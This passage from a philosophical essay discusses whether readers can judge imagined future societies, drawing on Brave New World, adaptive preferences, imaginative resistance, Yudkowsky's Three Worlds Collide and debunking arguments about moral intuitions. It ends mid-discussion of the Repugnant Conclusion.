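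Mond would deny that a society could make these changes and stay happy. He describes an experiment in which the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas neglected the land, went on strike and schemed to avoid low-grade work. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. He also says that when the government gave Ireland a four-hour working day, people became restless and took more soma.

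If Mond is right, the leap to the fourth claim is much smaller, because every happy managed society that could exist would need something like the castes. But Huxley made up both experiments, so they are only fictional evidence. Even if the Cyprus experiment had happened, it would have been a poor test, because technicians had conditioned the colonists for Alpha work. And Mond's islands are full of independent people who seem to live together without stunted servants, though Huxley doesn't explain who does the menial work there.

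### Does manufactured contentment count?

The Epsilons are content because the technicians made them want very little. Philosophers and economists have studied milder, real-life versions of this, called adaptive preferences.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster (not the Elster who wrote about outlandish cases) discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster asked whether someone adding up satisfied desires should say that the fox has lost nothing. He thought not, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from being manipulated by somebody else. The Epsilons were manipulated, but many writers now use "adaptive preference" for both their case and the fox's.

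One way to detect an adapted preference is to offer the person more options and see whether their wants change. The fox would presumably eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch. But an Epsilon would not take up physics if Mond opened the laboratories, because the technicians have removed both the ability and the wish. So this test would fail to detect the most thorough manipulation.

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticise governments and economists who measure people's well-being by how satisfied they are. He argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and keep their ambitions modest, so their satisfaction can hide severe deprivation. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began. Widows were far less likely than widowers to call their health poor, although there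 was no sign that they were healthier.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme taught them about their situation and their rights. Nussbaum concluded that we should judge a society partly by what its people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or take part in politics.

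But everyone adapts to their circumstances. Someone who loses interest in becoming a concert pianist after twenty years of playing badly has adjusted to limited options, and doesn't seem worse off for it. The dialysis patients whom Riis and colleagues studied had adapted to an illness, and it would be insulting to tell them that their good moods didn't count. It can also be insulting to tell poor women that their preferences are not really their own, especially if an outsider then decides what they ought to want.

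Contentment can be good in itself, and it can be evidence that nothing else is wrong. The dialysis patients' good moods are pleasant to have whatever caused them, and on most theories an Epsilon's pleasure also makes his life somewhat better. But his contentment is worthless as evidence, because the technicians would have made him equally content with any job, good or bad. An official who defends the castes by pointing out that nobody in them complains has shown only that the conditioning works.

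The philosopher L. W. Sumner took a stricter view of the first question. He argued in the 1990s that happiness makes up a person's well-being only when it is *authentic*, meaning that the person is informed about their life and judges it by their own values. Most of the happiness in the World State would fail this requirement. But nobody chooses their upbringing, and parents everywhere try to influence what their children value. Mond says that each of us goes through life inside a bottle, and that an Alpha's is just larger than an Epsilon's. Sumner therefore needs a way to distinguish education from conditioning. A natural test is whether an upbringing leaves people able to question it later, but some ordinary upbringings would fail that test too.

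### Warnings and complaints

In *Brave New World versus Island* (2007), Maartje Schermer finds that many writers on mood-altering drugs and human enhancement use Huxley's dystopia to introduce the dangers, often just for rhetorical effect. Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama are among the best-known authors she discusses.

Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it wrote *Beyond Therapy*. The report treats soma as an example of worthless contentment, because the drug separates "the feeling of happiness from leading a good life". This is an evaluative claim, and imagining soma may be a fair way to test it. Kass also predicted, in a 2000 essay that Schermer quotes, that with technology, compassion, free markets, moral pluralism and liberal democracy, "we can take ourselves to Brave New World all by ourselves". The novel can't support this prediction,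 and it doesn't even depict a society that got there this way. Huxley's World State arose after a devastating war, when frightened people accepted central control. Kass would need evidence from actual democracies, and he does tell his readers to look around them.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, opens *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) with the novel. He accepts that its people are healthy and happy, but thinks they have stopped being fully human because they no longer struggle, love, have families or make difficult moral choices. Schermer objects that it is unclear what "naturally human" means in such arguments, and that medicine interferes with nature all the time. Eradicating smallpox was good even though the disease was natural. The things Fukuyama lists may still matter, and if they do, their absence would be bad whether or not they are part of human nature.

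Nick Bostrom reads the novel as the opposite of a warning about enhancement. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), he describes it as a tragedy in which rulers use technology to cripple people's moral and intellectual abilities. The text supports this reading, since nobody in the novel has had their intelligence raised above the natural level, as *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* points out. The Alphas and Betas are about as clever as their jobs require, and technicians make everyone else less clever. Being horrified by this is no reason to fear a treatment that makes people cleverer. Kass and Fukuyama could answer that they worry more about comfort than intelligence, and that even the Alphas, whose intelligence hasn't been stunted, live shallow lives. Most Alphas do live shallow lives, but they have also been conditioned.

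David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, complains that Huxley rigged the novel against happiness by giving the World State features bound to repel his readers. *False Happiness*, an essay sharing this view, says Huxley implies that any happiness from a drug is false or inauthentic. It also argues against the idea that people need misery to appreciate happiness. People with chronic pain or depression don't need spells of happiness to know that they are suffering, so it is hard to see why happy people should need spells of suffering to know that they are happy.

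Pearce is right that soma is a bad test of drugs in general. People take it to avoid thinking, and the government hands it out to keep workers quiet. A fairer test would be a drug that made people cheerful but left them curious, affectionate and able to complain. If Huxley rigged the example, readers' horror at the World State is weak evidence that managed happiness is bad, but that doesn't show that managed happiness is good.

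Karnofsky suspects that Huxley hardly had to slant his story to make the society unappealing, because readers already tend to find detailed descriptions of the future dull, homogeneous and alien. He thinks Huxley amplified all three qualities. Everyone grows up in the same institutions. Monogamy has disappeared, and romantic choice seems to have disappeared too. In one scene, a boy recalls how horrible it was to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. The characters talk woodenly and speak with contempt of bad emotions that are a basic part of our lives. Karnofsky is also incredulous that the things the Savage agrees to in his grand final speech include typhoid.

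Mond offers part of this explanation. He tells the Savage that contentment has none of the glamour of a fight against misfortune, and that "Happiness is never grand". If he is right, the Savage would have found a good society squalid too. But dullness, sameness and strangeness don't explain everything, because readers would still object to damaging embryos' brains if the setting were exciting and familiar.

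### Huxley's second thoughts

In a foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley wrote that the book's most serious defect was that the Savage must choose between the World State and life on the reservation, which Huxley considered in some ways almost as abnormal. In 1932 he had found it amusing that people might have to choose between two kinds of madness. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles from the World State who cooperate freely, govern themselves in small groups and make technology serve people. He also admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had let the Savage speak more rationally than someone with his upbringing could.

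This weakens the famous debate as evidence. A reader who sides with the Savage prefers freedom with typhoid to soma with censorship, but Huxley never asks them to compare either with a society that has both vaccines and *Othello*.

The foreword also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the story. Huxley says that ruling with clubs and firing squads is inefficient, so an efficient dictatorship would make its subjects "love their servitude". He expected governments to sponsor large research programmes into how to do this, and thought this horror might arrive within a century. Readers can check his reasoning against real governments, and his record is mixed. He also thought all the world's governments would probably become more or less totalitarian before anyone put atomic energy to industrial use, which did not happen.

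In 1962, Huxley published *Island*, a utopian novel about a Pacific island called Pala. As Schermer describes it, groups of families help to raise each other's children, sexual life is very free, and the islanders condition children and assign jobs according to physique and temperament. They use a drug, moksha-medicine, but most of them take it only a few times a year, to understand themselves better. They learn from childhood to face and deal with suffering and death.

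So Pala has gentler forms of several things that readers dislike in the World State. Schermer thinks Pala's vision of life may be more attractive to us, and concludes that a drug's effects depend heavily on the society that uses it. Soma couldn't have the effect it does without the World State's shallow entertainment and lack of criticism, and moksha-medicine might not produce the same experience without Pala's education and religion.

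Huxley changed almost everything between *Brave New World* and *Island*, including how much he wanted readers to like the society, so comparing the two novels is not a controlled experiment. But a reader who judges Pala, the society in *Island*, to be good has a counterexample to the claim that every happy managed society is bad.

Schermer also notices that both societies have an official idea of the good life and hardly any dissenters. The World State sends its dissenters away. Pala's main dissenter is its crown prince, Murugan, who betrays the island to a neighbouring ruler who wants its oil. A reader who is uneasy about both places could be reacting to this uniformity, and could test that by imagining a Pala where half the population thinks moksha-medicine is nonsense and is free to say so.

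## Can readers imagine a world whose values they reject?

Readers of *Brave New World* accept that technicians can grow people in bottles. But if Huxley had added that it was right to stunt the Epsilons' brains, most readers would have concluded that the narrator had terrible views, rather than accepting this as another fact about his world. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*, which is readers' difficulty or unwillingness to accept certain claims as true in a fiction, especially moral claims they reject.

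According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, David Hume argued in 1757 that modern readers could easily enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, or whose authors held false beliefs about the world. But he thought that when a poet describes vicious behaviour without condemning it, readers need "a very violent effort" to share the poet's feelings, and that it is improper to try.

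The standard modern example comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who in 1994 imagined a story whose narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. Readers accept many things they know are false for the sake of a story. Miyazono and Liao's *The Cognitive Architecture of Imaginative Resistance* quotes Walton's examples of a ring that makes its wearer invisible and a Scottish village that appears and disappears every hundred years. But readers don't accept that Giselda did the right thing, only that the narrator thinks so. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this a "doubling of the narrator", because readers become aware of the narrator as a person with opinions and want to reply, "That's what you think".

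### Accepting, imagining and being jarred

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Brian Weatherson tells a story about Jack and Jill, who stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. Craig shoots them for holding up the traffic. The narrator adds that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere else. Weatherson asks why readers don't accept this last sentence as true in the story, when they accept on the author's word that Craig had a gun. He asks separately why they find it hard to imagine, why it jars, and why such a sentence makes a story worse as literature.

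Accepting something as true in a story is different from imagining it. *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (Liao, Strohminger and Sripada, 2014) illustrates the difference with Oedipus. Someone who reads a plot summary to learn the facts may accept that Oedipus discovers his lover is his mother without imagining it, while someone reading the play may imagine what would have happened if he had never found out, without accepting this as true in the play.

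Some sentences jar readers only briefly. Liao and Gendler's *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance* gives the example of a magical realist novel in which a character is literally washed into the world on a tide of tears. Readers are puzzled until they learn how that world works. With Giselda, the difficulty remains even after they understand the story.

### Unwilling or unable?

Gendler argued in 2000 that readers are unwilling to imagine that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. People often come to believe things they read in fiction. For example, someone might learn from a novel about San Francisco doctors that the thyroid can grow back after surgery. Gendler thinks readers suspect that the author wants them to believe that girls' lives are worth less, and they refuse to imagine it because they don't want to see real girls that way. She doubts that they are unable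 to imagine it, because people can imagine even contradictions. To show this, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven.

Readers can reasonably worry about adopting a story's views, since experiments have found that absorbing stories can affect people's beliefs. But Gendler also has to explain why readers are more suspicious of moral claims than of others. She answers that moral claims, if true at all, are true in every possible world, and that people really disagree about them. Franzén, in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, objects that the same is true of claims about what a person is. He believes that people are living human bodies, yet he has no trouble accepting Dante's *Inferno*, in which people are immaterial souls. Gendler could reply that few readers mind adopting a mistaken theory of the soul, whereas adopting contempt for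 girls would be harmful. But then the explanation depends on how dangerous a view seems rather than on the special features of moral claims.

Walton suspects instead that readers can't imagine that Giselda was right, because moral facts depend on other facts. If one killing is right and another is wrong, they must differ in some other way. Weatherson developed this into a rule about fiction. If a claim can only be true because of more basic facts, and a story describes those facts, then the claim is true in the story only if something about those facts makes it true. Once an author has decided whether Craig had a gun and why he fired it, she can't also decide whether he was right.

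This rule also applies outside morality. Weatherson imagines a version of *Don Quixote* in which the hero's television is exactly like an ordinary knife. Readers resist the claim that it is a television because nothing about the object could make it one.

Kathleen Stock argues that readers resist the claim about Giselda only because they can't think of a context that would make it true. They might accept it if every girl in her town who was allowed to live faced unspeakable slavery. Weatherson can answer that adding this context changes the facts the moral claim depends on, and that the original story implies there is nothing more to know. Franzén's example of Dante is harder for Weatherson to answer. On his view, readers who believe that being a person depends on having a living body should resist the *Inferno*, but Franzén doesn't.

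Franzén's own explanation is that readers set aside their beliefs when they enter a story but keep their feelings. He thinks whether something is cruel or beautiful depends on the feelings of the person judging it, much as whether food is tasty depends on that person's taste. An author can change what Giselda does, but readers still judge it by their own feelings, and they don't accept that she was right because they don't feel approval.

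Many philosophers reject this theory of value because they think cruelty would be wrong however anyone felt about it. They could say that readers keep their moral beliefs when they read fiction, and that their feelings follow from those beliefs. Franzén also admits that his explanation would be less plausible if readers often judged fictional actions by standards other than their own feelings. Some experiments on genre seem to show that they do.

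### Does genre make a difference?

Walton asked why there is science fiction but no "morality fiction". Liao answers in *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* that morality fiction does exist, and gives myths as an example. A genre's conventions limit what an author can make true in a story, and knowing those conventions affects what readers find easy to imagine. A realistic novel normally follows real-world morality, but in a myth whatever the gods command may be right.

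Liao and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 107 students read a story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a magic mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares this just. Students who personally disagreed with Zeus found it harder to imagine that the trick was right (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match) and were less willing to accept that it was right in the story (0.50). Liao and colleagues asked 33 of the students how well they knew Greek mythology. Those who knew it better found the claim easier to imagine (0.54) and accept (0.52).

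In the second experiment, 30 people each read two stories, one presented as part of a police procedural set in Texas in 2010 and the other as part of an Aztec creation myth. In both, a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must be sacrificed to bring back the light, and a mother reluctantly hands over her newborn. Participants rated two statements about each mother from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

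| Statement | Police procedural | Aztec myth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother believed she did the right thing | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| The mother did the right thing | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The difference in the first row was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in the second was not. Readers could easily accept that a mother believed something they rejected, but they were less willing to accept that she was right, especially in the Texas story.

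This is weaker evidence for "morality fiction" than it may seem. The Aztec readers' 4.2 is barely above the middle of the scale, so they were divided rather than persuaded. Neither story has a narrator who says the mother was right, whereas Giselda's does. Readers of the myth may also have assumed that the gods were real and that the sun would never return without a sacrifice, while readers of the Texas story probably thought the preacher was deluded. If so, both groups may have applied the same values to different facts, as Walton and Weatherson would expect.

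Franzén suggests that people who said Hippolytos was right may have been reporting Zeus's standards rather than their own. Similarly, someone watching a cat enjoy its dinner can say the food is tasty without wanting any.

### Who resists, and what they resist

The psychologists Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black compared several kinds of imaginary world in *Impossible or improbable* (2016). People found worlds with a different morality harder to imagine than worlds with unlikely events, but easier than worlds with contradictions. This fits Walton's contrast between Giselda and the magic ring, but the moral examples might have been harder to imagine just because they were stranger.

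People also differ a lot in how strongly they resist. In a blog post also called *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, Black describes her 2017 study with Barnes, which measured resistance with a questionnaire and by asking how easily people could imagine scenarios such as Giselda's. More easily disgusted people resisted more on both measures. Black and Barnes had expected this because they thought resistance might come partly from a fear of moral contagion, which is close to Gendler's explanation. The correlation doesn't establish that explanation, but it suggests that one reader could resist an imaginary society more than another because they are more squeamish.

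In *Morality and the imagination*, Black and Barnes (2020) had people try to invent and describe worlds instead of just reading about them. Each participant attempted a morally deviant world, a dystopian one and a fantastical one, and reported how easy this was. Black and Barnes conclude that people's real moral beliefs interfere with what they can imagine. The dystopia was a useful comparison because it can contain terrible actions without anyone having to agree that they are right.

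Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether strangeness could explain the difference between moral and factual claims. Each of the 845 participants left after exclusions read one of 24 short scenarios. Half of the scenarios contained a strange claim about the facts, and the others contained a strange claim about morality, humour or beauty. One scenario describes a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches as anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful works ever made, depending on the version. Participants rated how weird the claim was, how hard it was to imagine, and whether they would accept it as true in a story.

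In one study, a claim's weirdness accounted for 27% of the variation in how hard participants found it to imagine, and whether the claim was evaluative or factual explained only another 2%. Weirdness explained 6% of the variation in whether they accepted the claim as true in the story, and the type of claim explained another 13%. Evaluative claims may therefore be no harder to imagine than equally weird factual ones, but readers are less willing to accept them as true in the story. Only one of the three evaluative topics was moral, so the study can't rule out a special effect of morality on imagination.

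These results suggest that imaginative resistance may have more than one explanation. Lonigro (2024), in *Towards a Two-Level Account of Imaginative Resistance*, distinguishes difficulty in processing what a story describes from difficulty in endorsing an attitude towards it. A reader of a story about a strange future could have either difficulty or both.

### An author cannot make a future good by saying so

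Suppose that in a novel set in 2300, doctors remove every baby's capacity for grief, and the narrator calls this the greatest moral advance in history. The author can make it true in the story that doctors do this, that the procedure is painless and that nobody regrets it. But a reader can accept all this and still deny that the procedure is a moral advance.

A reader who resists the narrator's praise may have noticed that grief is part of loving someone, and that these people have lost something important. Or the reader may be attached to a feature of human life that people in 2300 are right not to miss. Resistance could feel the same in both cases. Franzén points out that most of us would resist a novel about Nelson Mandela whose author declared that the fight against apartheid was wrong, although many people have believed this. Some of those people would presumably have resisted a novel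 that called the fight right. So resistance is strong evidence against an imagined society's values only if the reader would seldom resist values that are unfamiliar but correct.

Prejudice can affect resistance too. The philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences side with very immoral men, such as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, more readily than with comparable women, because the women also violate expectations about their sex. A reader could object to a cruel ruler in a future society partly because she is a woman, while believing they object only to her cruelty.

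A lack of resistance isn't reliable either. Bradford Skow's example is *My Side of the Mountain*, a 1959 children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old boy runs away to live alone in a hollow tree. Months later, his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home without him the next day. Skow didn't question the father's behaviour when he first read the book, though he thinks most readers would call it bad parenting if asked. He concludes that readers resist a story's moral judgement only when they notice the question of whether it is correct. A writer could therefore get readers to accept an injustice in a cheerful utopia by never drawing attention to it.

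Readers who do resist can use Weatherson's rule to ask which facts would have to be different for the narrator's praise to be true. Someone who objects to the removal of grief might find that their objection relies on a prediction that people without grief would neglect each other. Morris's worry about early retirement also relied on a prediction.

Readers can also set the narrator aside, suppose that the unfamiliar value is right, and reason from there. Liao thinks that people have little trouble asking "what if female infanticide were morally right?" when they are working out what would follow, rather than reading a story for pleasure. Someone who supposed that grief was worthless could work out what people in 2300 would say about our funerals. This would help the reader understand their outlook, but it wouldn't show that they were right.

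### Real and notional confrontations

In "The Truth in Relativism", an essay from the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Williams asked when it makes sense to judge another way of life at all. He distinguished two ways people can confront an outlook that conflicts with their own. In a *real confrontation*, both outlooks are real options for some group, meaning that the group either already has the outlook or could adopt it in its actual historical circumstances without losing its hold on reality or deceiving itself on a large scale. In a *notional confrontation*, people know about both outlooks, but at least one is not a real option for them. Williams's examples include the life of a medieval samurai. Someone today could buy the armour and learn the code, but the society that made it possible to live as a samurai no longer exists.

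Williams thought that judgements of right and wrong have little point when a confrontation is purely notional. People can still call the samurai's outlook wrong, but the judgement makes no difference to their own lives. In his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he suggested that judgements about the justice of a distant society might be an exception.

Readers may learn more from imaginative resistance about whether an outlook is a real option for them than about whether it is correct. Someone who can't imagine approving of a samurai's readiness to kill himself over a point of honour probably couldn't live by his code without pretending. But that wouldn't show whether the code was a good one for the samurai.

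Nobody alive today can live as a samurai or live in 2300, but our decisions may affect what happens in 2300, while they can't affect medieval Japan. A society could reach a very foreign outlook through a series of small changes, each of which was a real option for the people who made it. People deciding whether to make the first change have a practical reason to judge where it might lead, even if the final outlook is not a real option for them. So Williams's reason for not judging the samurai doesn't apply to futures that people can help bring about or prevent.

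### When three moralities meet

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a difference in values is at first a curiosity but soon leads to real conflict. A human starship meets the Babyeaters, an alien species whose members eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and suffer. The Babyeaters' ancestors produced far more young than they could feed, so parents who spared their own were cheating everyone else. The Babyeaters now regard eating children as the foundation of morality and pity humans for not doing it.

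Readers can imagine this without much resistance because they only have to accept that the Babyeaters *believe* they are right. Liao and colleagues' participants likewise accepted that the mother in Texas believed she was doing right. Yudkowsky also explains how the Babyeaters' belief evolved, which makes it easier to understand without making it true.

A second species, the Superhappies, then arrives. They have abolished suffering among themselves and are horrified that humans let their children feel pain and heartbreak. They intend to change all three species. The Babyeaters will eat their young only before they become conscious, and humans will lose their capacity to suffer. The Superhappies will also adopt some of the others' values and expect humans to do the same. In one ending, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, the crew destroys a star, killing billions of people, to stop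 the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity.

The human characters' society is harder for readers to accept. It has legalised non-consensual sex, and younger members of the crew can't understand why it was ever illegal. Many readers who have accepted starships and aliens won't accept that this society is right to allow it, and the story describes nothing that could justify it.

Most of the human crew want to stop the Babyeaters from eating their children, and the Superhappies want to stop humans from letting theirs suffer. A reader who supports the first intervention and opposes the second can't defend this just by saying that the Babyeaters' values are repellent, because the Superhappies find ours repellent too. But the reader can point out that the Babyeaters' children lose their lives, while human children who feel pain may also grow up, make friends and be glad to be alive. The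 Superhappies could reply that children would be even better off with these things without pain, so the reader would still have to explain what good the pain does.

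## Are moral intuitions reliable about worlds far from experience?

A reader who thinks the Superhappies are wrong to abolish suffering relies on an intuition formed in a world where everyone suffers. Living in that world may have taught the reader something important about suffering, or left them unable to judge a life without it.

A *debunking argument* tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no suitable connection with its truth. If you learn that you believe your neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist suggested it, you should stop trusting the belief, although your neighbour might still be a thief. A debunking argument about intuitions concerning distant worlds has three premises:

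1. Our moral intuitions come from evolution, from our culture and from our personal experience.
2. None of these involved a world like the one described.
3. Intuitions are reliable about a world only if whatever shaped them involved worlds like it in the ways that matter.

If all three are true, our intuitions about the world described might still be correct, but having them gives us no reason to think so.

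The argument depends heavily on what counts as "like". If guards in a city of 2300 beat children for fun, a reader needs no experience of 2300 to judge this wrong, because cruelty to children is familiar. But if the city's children can't feel pain or fear and never remember the beatings, the reader's experience is much less relevant. So it makes more sense to apply the argument to particular features of a world than to the whole.

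### Does it debunk everything?

The philosopher Sharon Street makes a much wider argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures who thought they should attack their offspring would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street accepts that culture and rational reflection have shaped our values too, and she calls her evolutionary claims speculative.

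Street argues against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to these independent facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. A realist could reply that our ancestors survived because they could grasp facts about value. She thinks this is bad science, because parents who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not there is any independent fact that they should. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes, not that all our values are mistaken.

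Anyone who distrusts intuitions only about distant worlds is assuming that intuitions about familiar things are at least fairly reliable, and has to explain why. If the evolution and culture that shaped our intuitions had no connection with moral truth, our intuitions about ordinary life would be as unreliable as our intuitions about 2300, and distance from experience would make no difference.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011) gives realists a way to defend that assumption. If pain is usually bad, many of our judgements will be right because evolution has made us dislike what hurts us, even though natural selection favours survival rather than moral insight. If pain is not usually bad, most of our values are badly wrong, and realists should accept this. Either way, Skarsaune argues, Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. This defence works better for ordinary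 life than for places like Huxley's World State, where technicians have changed what people enjoy and what repels us may no longer hurt them.

The narrow argument can still work if Street is right that value depends on our attitudes. People have had centuries to reflect on lying and theft, so their intuitions about these are better evidence of what they would value after reflection than their first reaction to a city of immortals is.

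Some of the narrow argument doesn't depend on any theory of moral truth, because many intuitions rely on predictions. We disapprove of lying to a friend partly because we expect the friend to find out and be hurt. We can check that expectation against ordinary experience, but we can't check what lies would do among people who share all their memories.

### Unfamiliar problems

The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people should rely less on gut reactions when they face unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions, like the automatic settings, are efficient but inflexible, while conscious reasoning is slower but can adapt to new situations. In a longer paper with the same title, Greene (2014) argues that automatic reactions can work well only if genes, culture or personal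 experience have supplied the information they need. He thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if we had reliable instincts about moral problems for which all three are inadequate.

It can be hard to tell which moral problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what an unfamiliar problem is and whether moral problems can be classified this way. If a problem is unfamiliar when our experience is inadequate for solving it, we may need to know the right answer before we can tell whether the problem is unfamiliar. A life of ten thousand years is clearly unfamiliar, since nobody has lived one. But a council that assigns jobs is at least partly familiar, because people have lived in armies, monasteries and planned economies.

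Conscious reasoning also needs premises. Someone who calculates that a strange world is good because it contains the most happiness relies on the judgement that happiness is what matters. That judgement came from evolution, culture and experience too, so conscious reasoning doesn't remove the problem. It does make the premise explicit, which helps other people question it.

The philosopher Edouard Machery gives a different reason for doubt in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that philosophers' cases are often unusual and separate features that normally go together. Pushing someone off a bridge, for example, usually does far more harm than good, but in one of the trolley cases it saves five lives. People have learned to judge violence and harm together, so their judgement may go wrong when a case has one without the other.

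The people in the invented council town are content even though they don't control their own lives. In ordinary life, people under others' complete control are often miserable, which may be why some readers suspect that the townspeople are secretly miserable too.

Defenders of thought experiments can rightly reply that separating features is the point. If contentment and control always went together, nobody could find out whether control mattered in itself. But a necessary method can still give unreliable results. Real cases that partly separate the same features can serve as a check. For example, monks and nuns who have vowed obedience let others assign their work, and many seem content. Readers who don't object to monasteries should ask what makes the town worse. The answer may be that the town's residents, unlike monks and nuns, didn't choose their way of life, which is a better reason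 to dislike the town than assuming they must be unhappy.

### Is there wisdom in repugnance?

Leon Kass thinks a strong feeling can be wise even if nobody can explain it. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning, he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His examples include the horror people feel at father-daughter incest and at eating human flesh. He doubted that anyone could fully justify this horror by argument, but denied that this made it suspect. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.

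Most people still feel the revulsions in Kass's examples but have abandoned others. Gallup found in 1958 that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Many opponents had felt disgust they couldn't justify, and it reflected no hidden wisdom. In vitro fertilisation also repelled many people at first, and Kass himself objected to it in the early 1970s. Much of this unease faded as healthy children were born and grew up.

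Someone in 1958 who felt disgust at both interracial marriage and incest couldn't have told from the feeling alone that the two cases were different. So even if disgust is sometimes a good moral guide, we need some other way to recognise when it is.

This test uses our present views to decide which past revulsions were mistaken, and later generations may disagree with us. Kass thought that people had sometimes been wrong to give up their revulsions. But the test isn't entirely circular. Some opponents of in vitro fertilisation predicted that it would harm the children, and people could check that prediction without first agreeing about morality.

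In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition as the product of flexible learning. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and Railton thinks moral intuition can be a similar skill. He discusses a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt invented, in which a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people insist that this is wrong but struggle to say why. Railton compares it to siblings playing Russian roulette for fun, which is a terrible idea even if they both survive. Someone who disapproves of the incest may be responding sensibly to the risk, even though things turn out well in the story.

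Railton's account fits both the lasting revulsion at incest and the fading unease about in vitro fertilisation, since people learned more about how the children fared. The disgust at mixed marriages is harder for it to explain. White Americans who grew up under segregation had plenty of experience of race, but that experience was distorted by a society that punished people for crossing racial lines, and a flexible learner can learn prejudice from such a society.

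If Railton is right, intuitions about familiar matters deserve more trust than Greene's comparison with a camera suggests. But the nurse's intuition is good because she has seen what happened to many patients. Nobody has seen anyone live for ten thousand years, so Railton's defence gives us much less reason to trust our intuitions about such lives.

People can also fail to feel revulsion when they should. Yudkowsky mentions that setting cats on fire was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century. A reader's calm acceptance of an imagined society may therefore be as mistaken as their disgust.

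### When a better world is shocking

The burning cats come from *Eutopia is Scary*, where Yudkowsky argues that hindsight hides how shocking progress can be. We see history as moving from absurd conditions, such as women not having the vote, towards normal ones. Benjamin Franklin would find our world strange because he would not have adjusted to the changes one at a time.

Franklin would also be shocked by things that are not improvements. Women judges might alarm him as much as nuclear missiles would, and he couldn't judge from the strength of his alarm which was the better development.

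As an invented example, suppose that only 20 of 1,000 possible radical changes to our world are improvements. If 90% of the improvements and 95% of the other changes would shock us, we would be shocked by 18 improvements and 931 other changes. A shocking change would then have a 1.9% chance of being an improvement, compared with 2% for a change picked at random. If we swap the two percentages, so that improvements are slightly more likely to shock us, the chance rises only to 2.1%. Shock, like a reader's dislike of unfamiliar worlds, is weak evidence about whether a change is good if good changes cause it about as often as bad ones.

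When writing fiction, Yudkowsky disliked the self-indulgence of inventing a world that suited him, so he tried to invent a better one where he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. In this world, for example, discussing science in public is rude for the same reason as telling someone how a film ends. In his imagination, the result worked better than his serious proposals, which he had designed to look "sober and safe and sane".

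But he admitted only ideas that already seemed arguably good, so he did not identify them by shock alone. Shock may have helped him consider ideas he would otherwise have dismissed. He also found this world so seductive that he began to think abolishing textbooks might really be a good idea. He may have overcome a prejudice, or spent so long on his own story that it distorted his judgment.

### Populations too large to imagine

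A world can also be far from experience because of its size alone. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the total view implies that the second population is better. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "Repugnant Conclusion", and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

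The philosopher John Broome doubts we should rely on this reaction. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he argues that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. Surveys suggest people have trouble with much smaller numbers. In a study published in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

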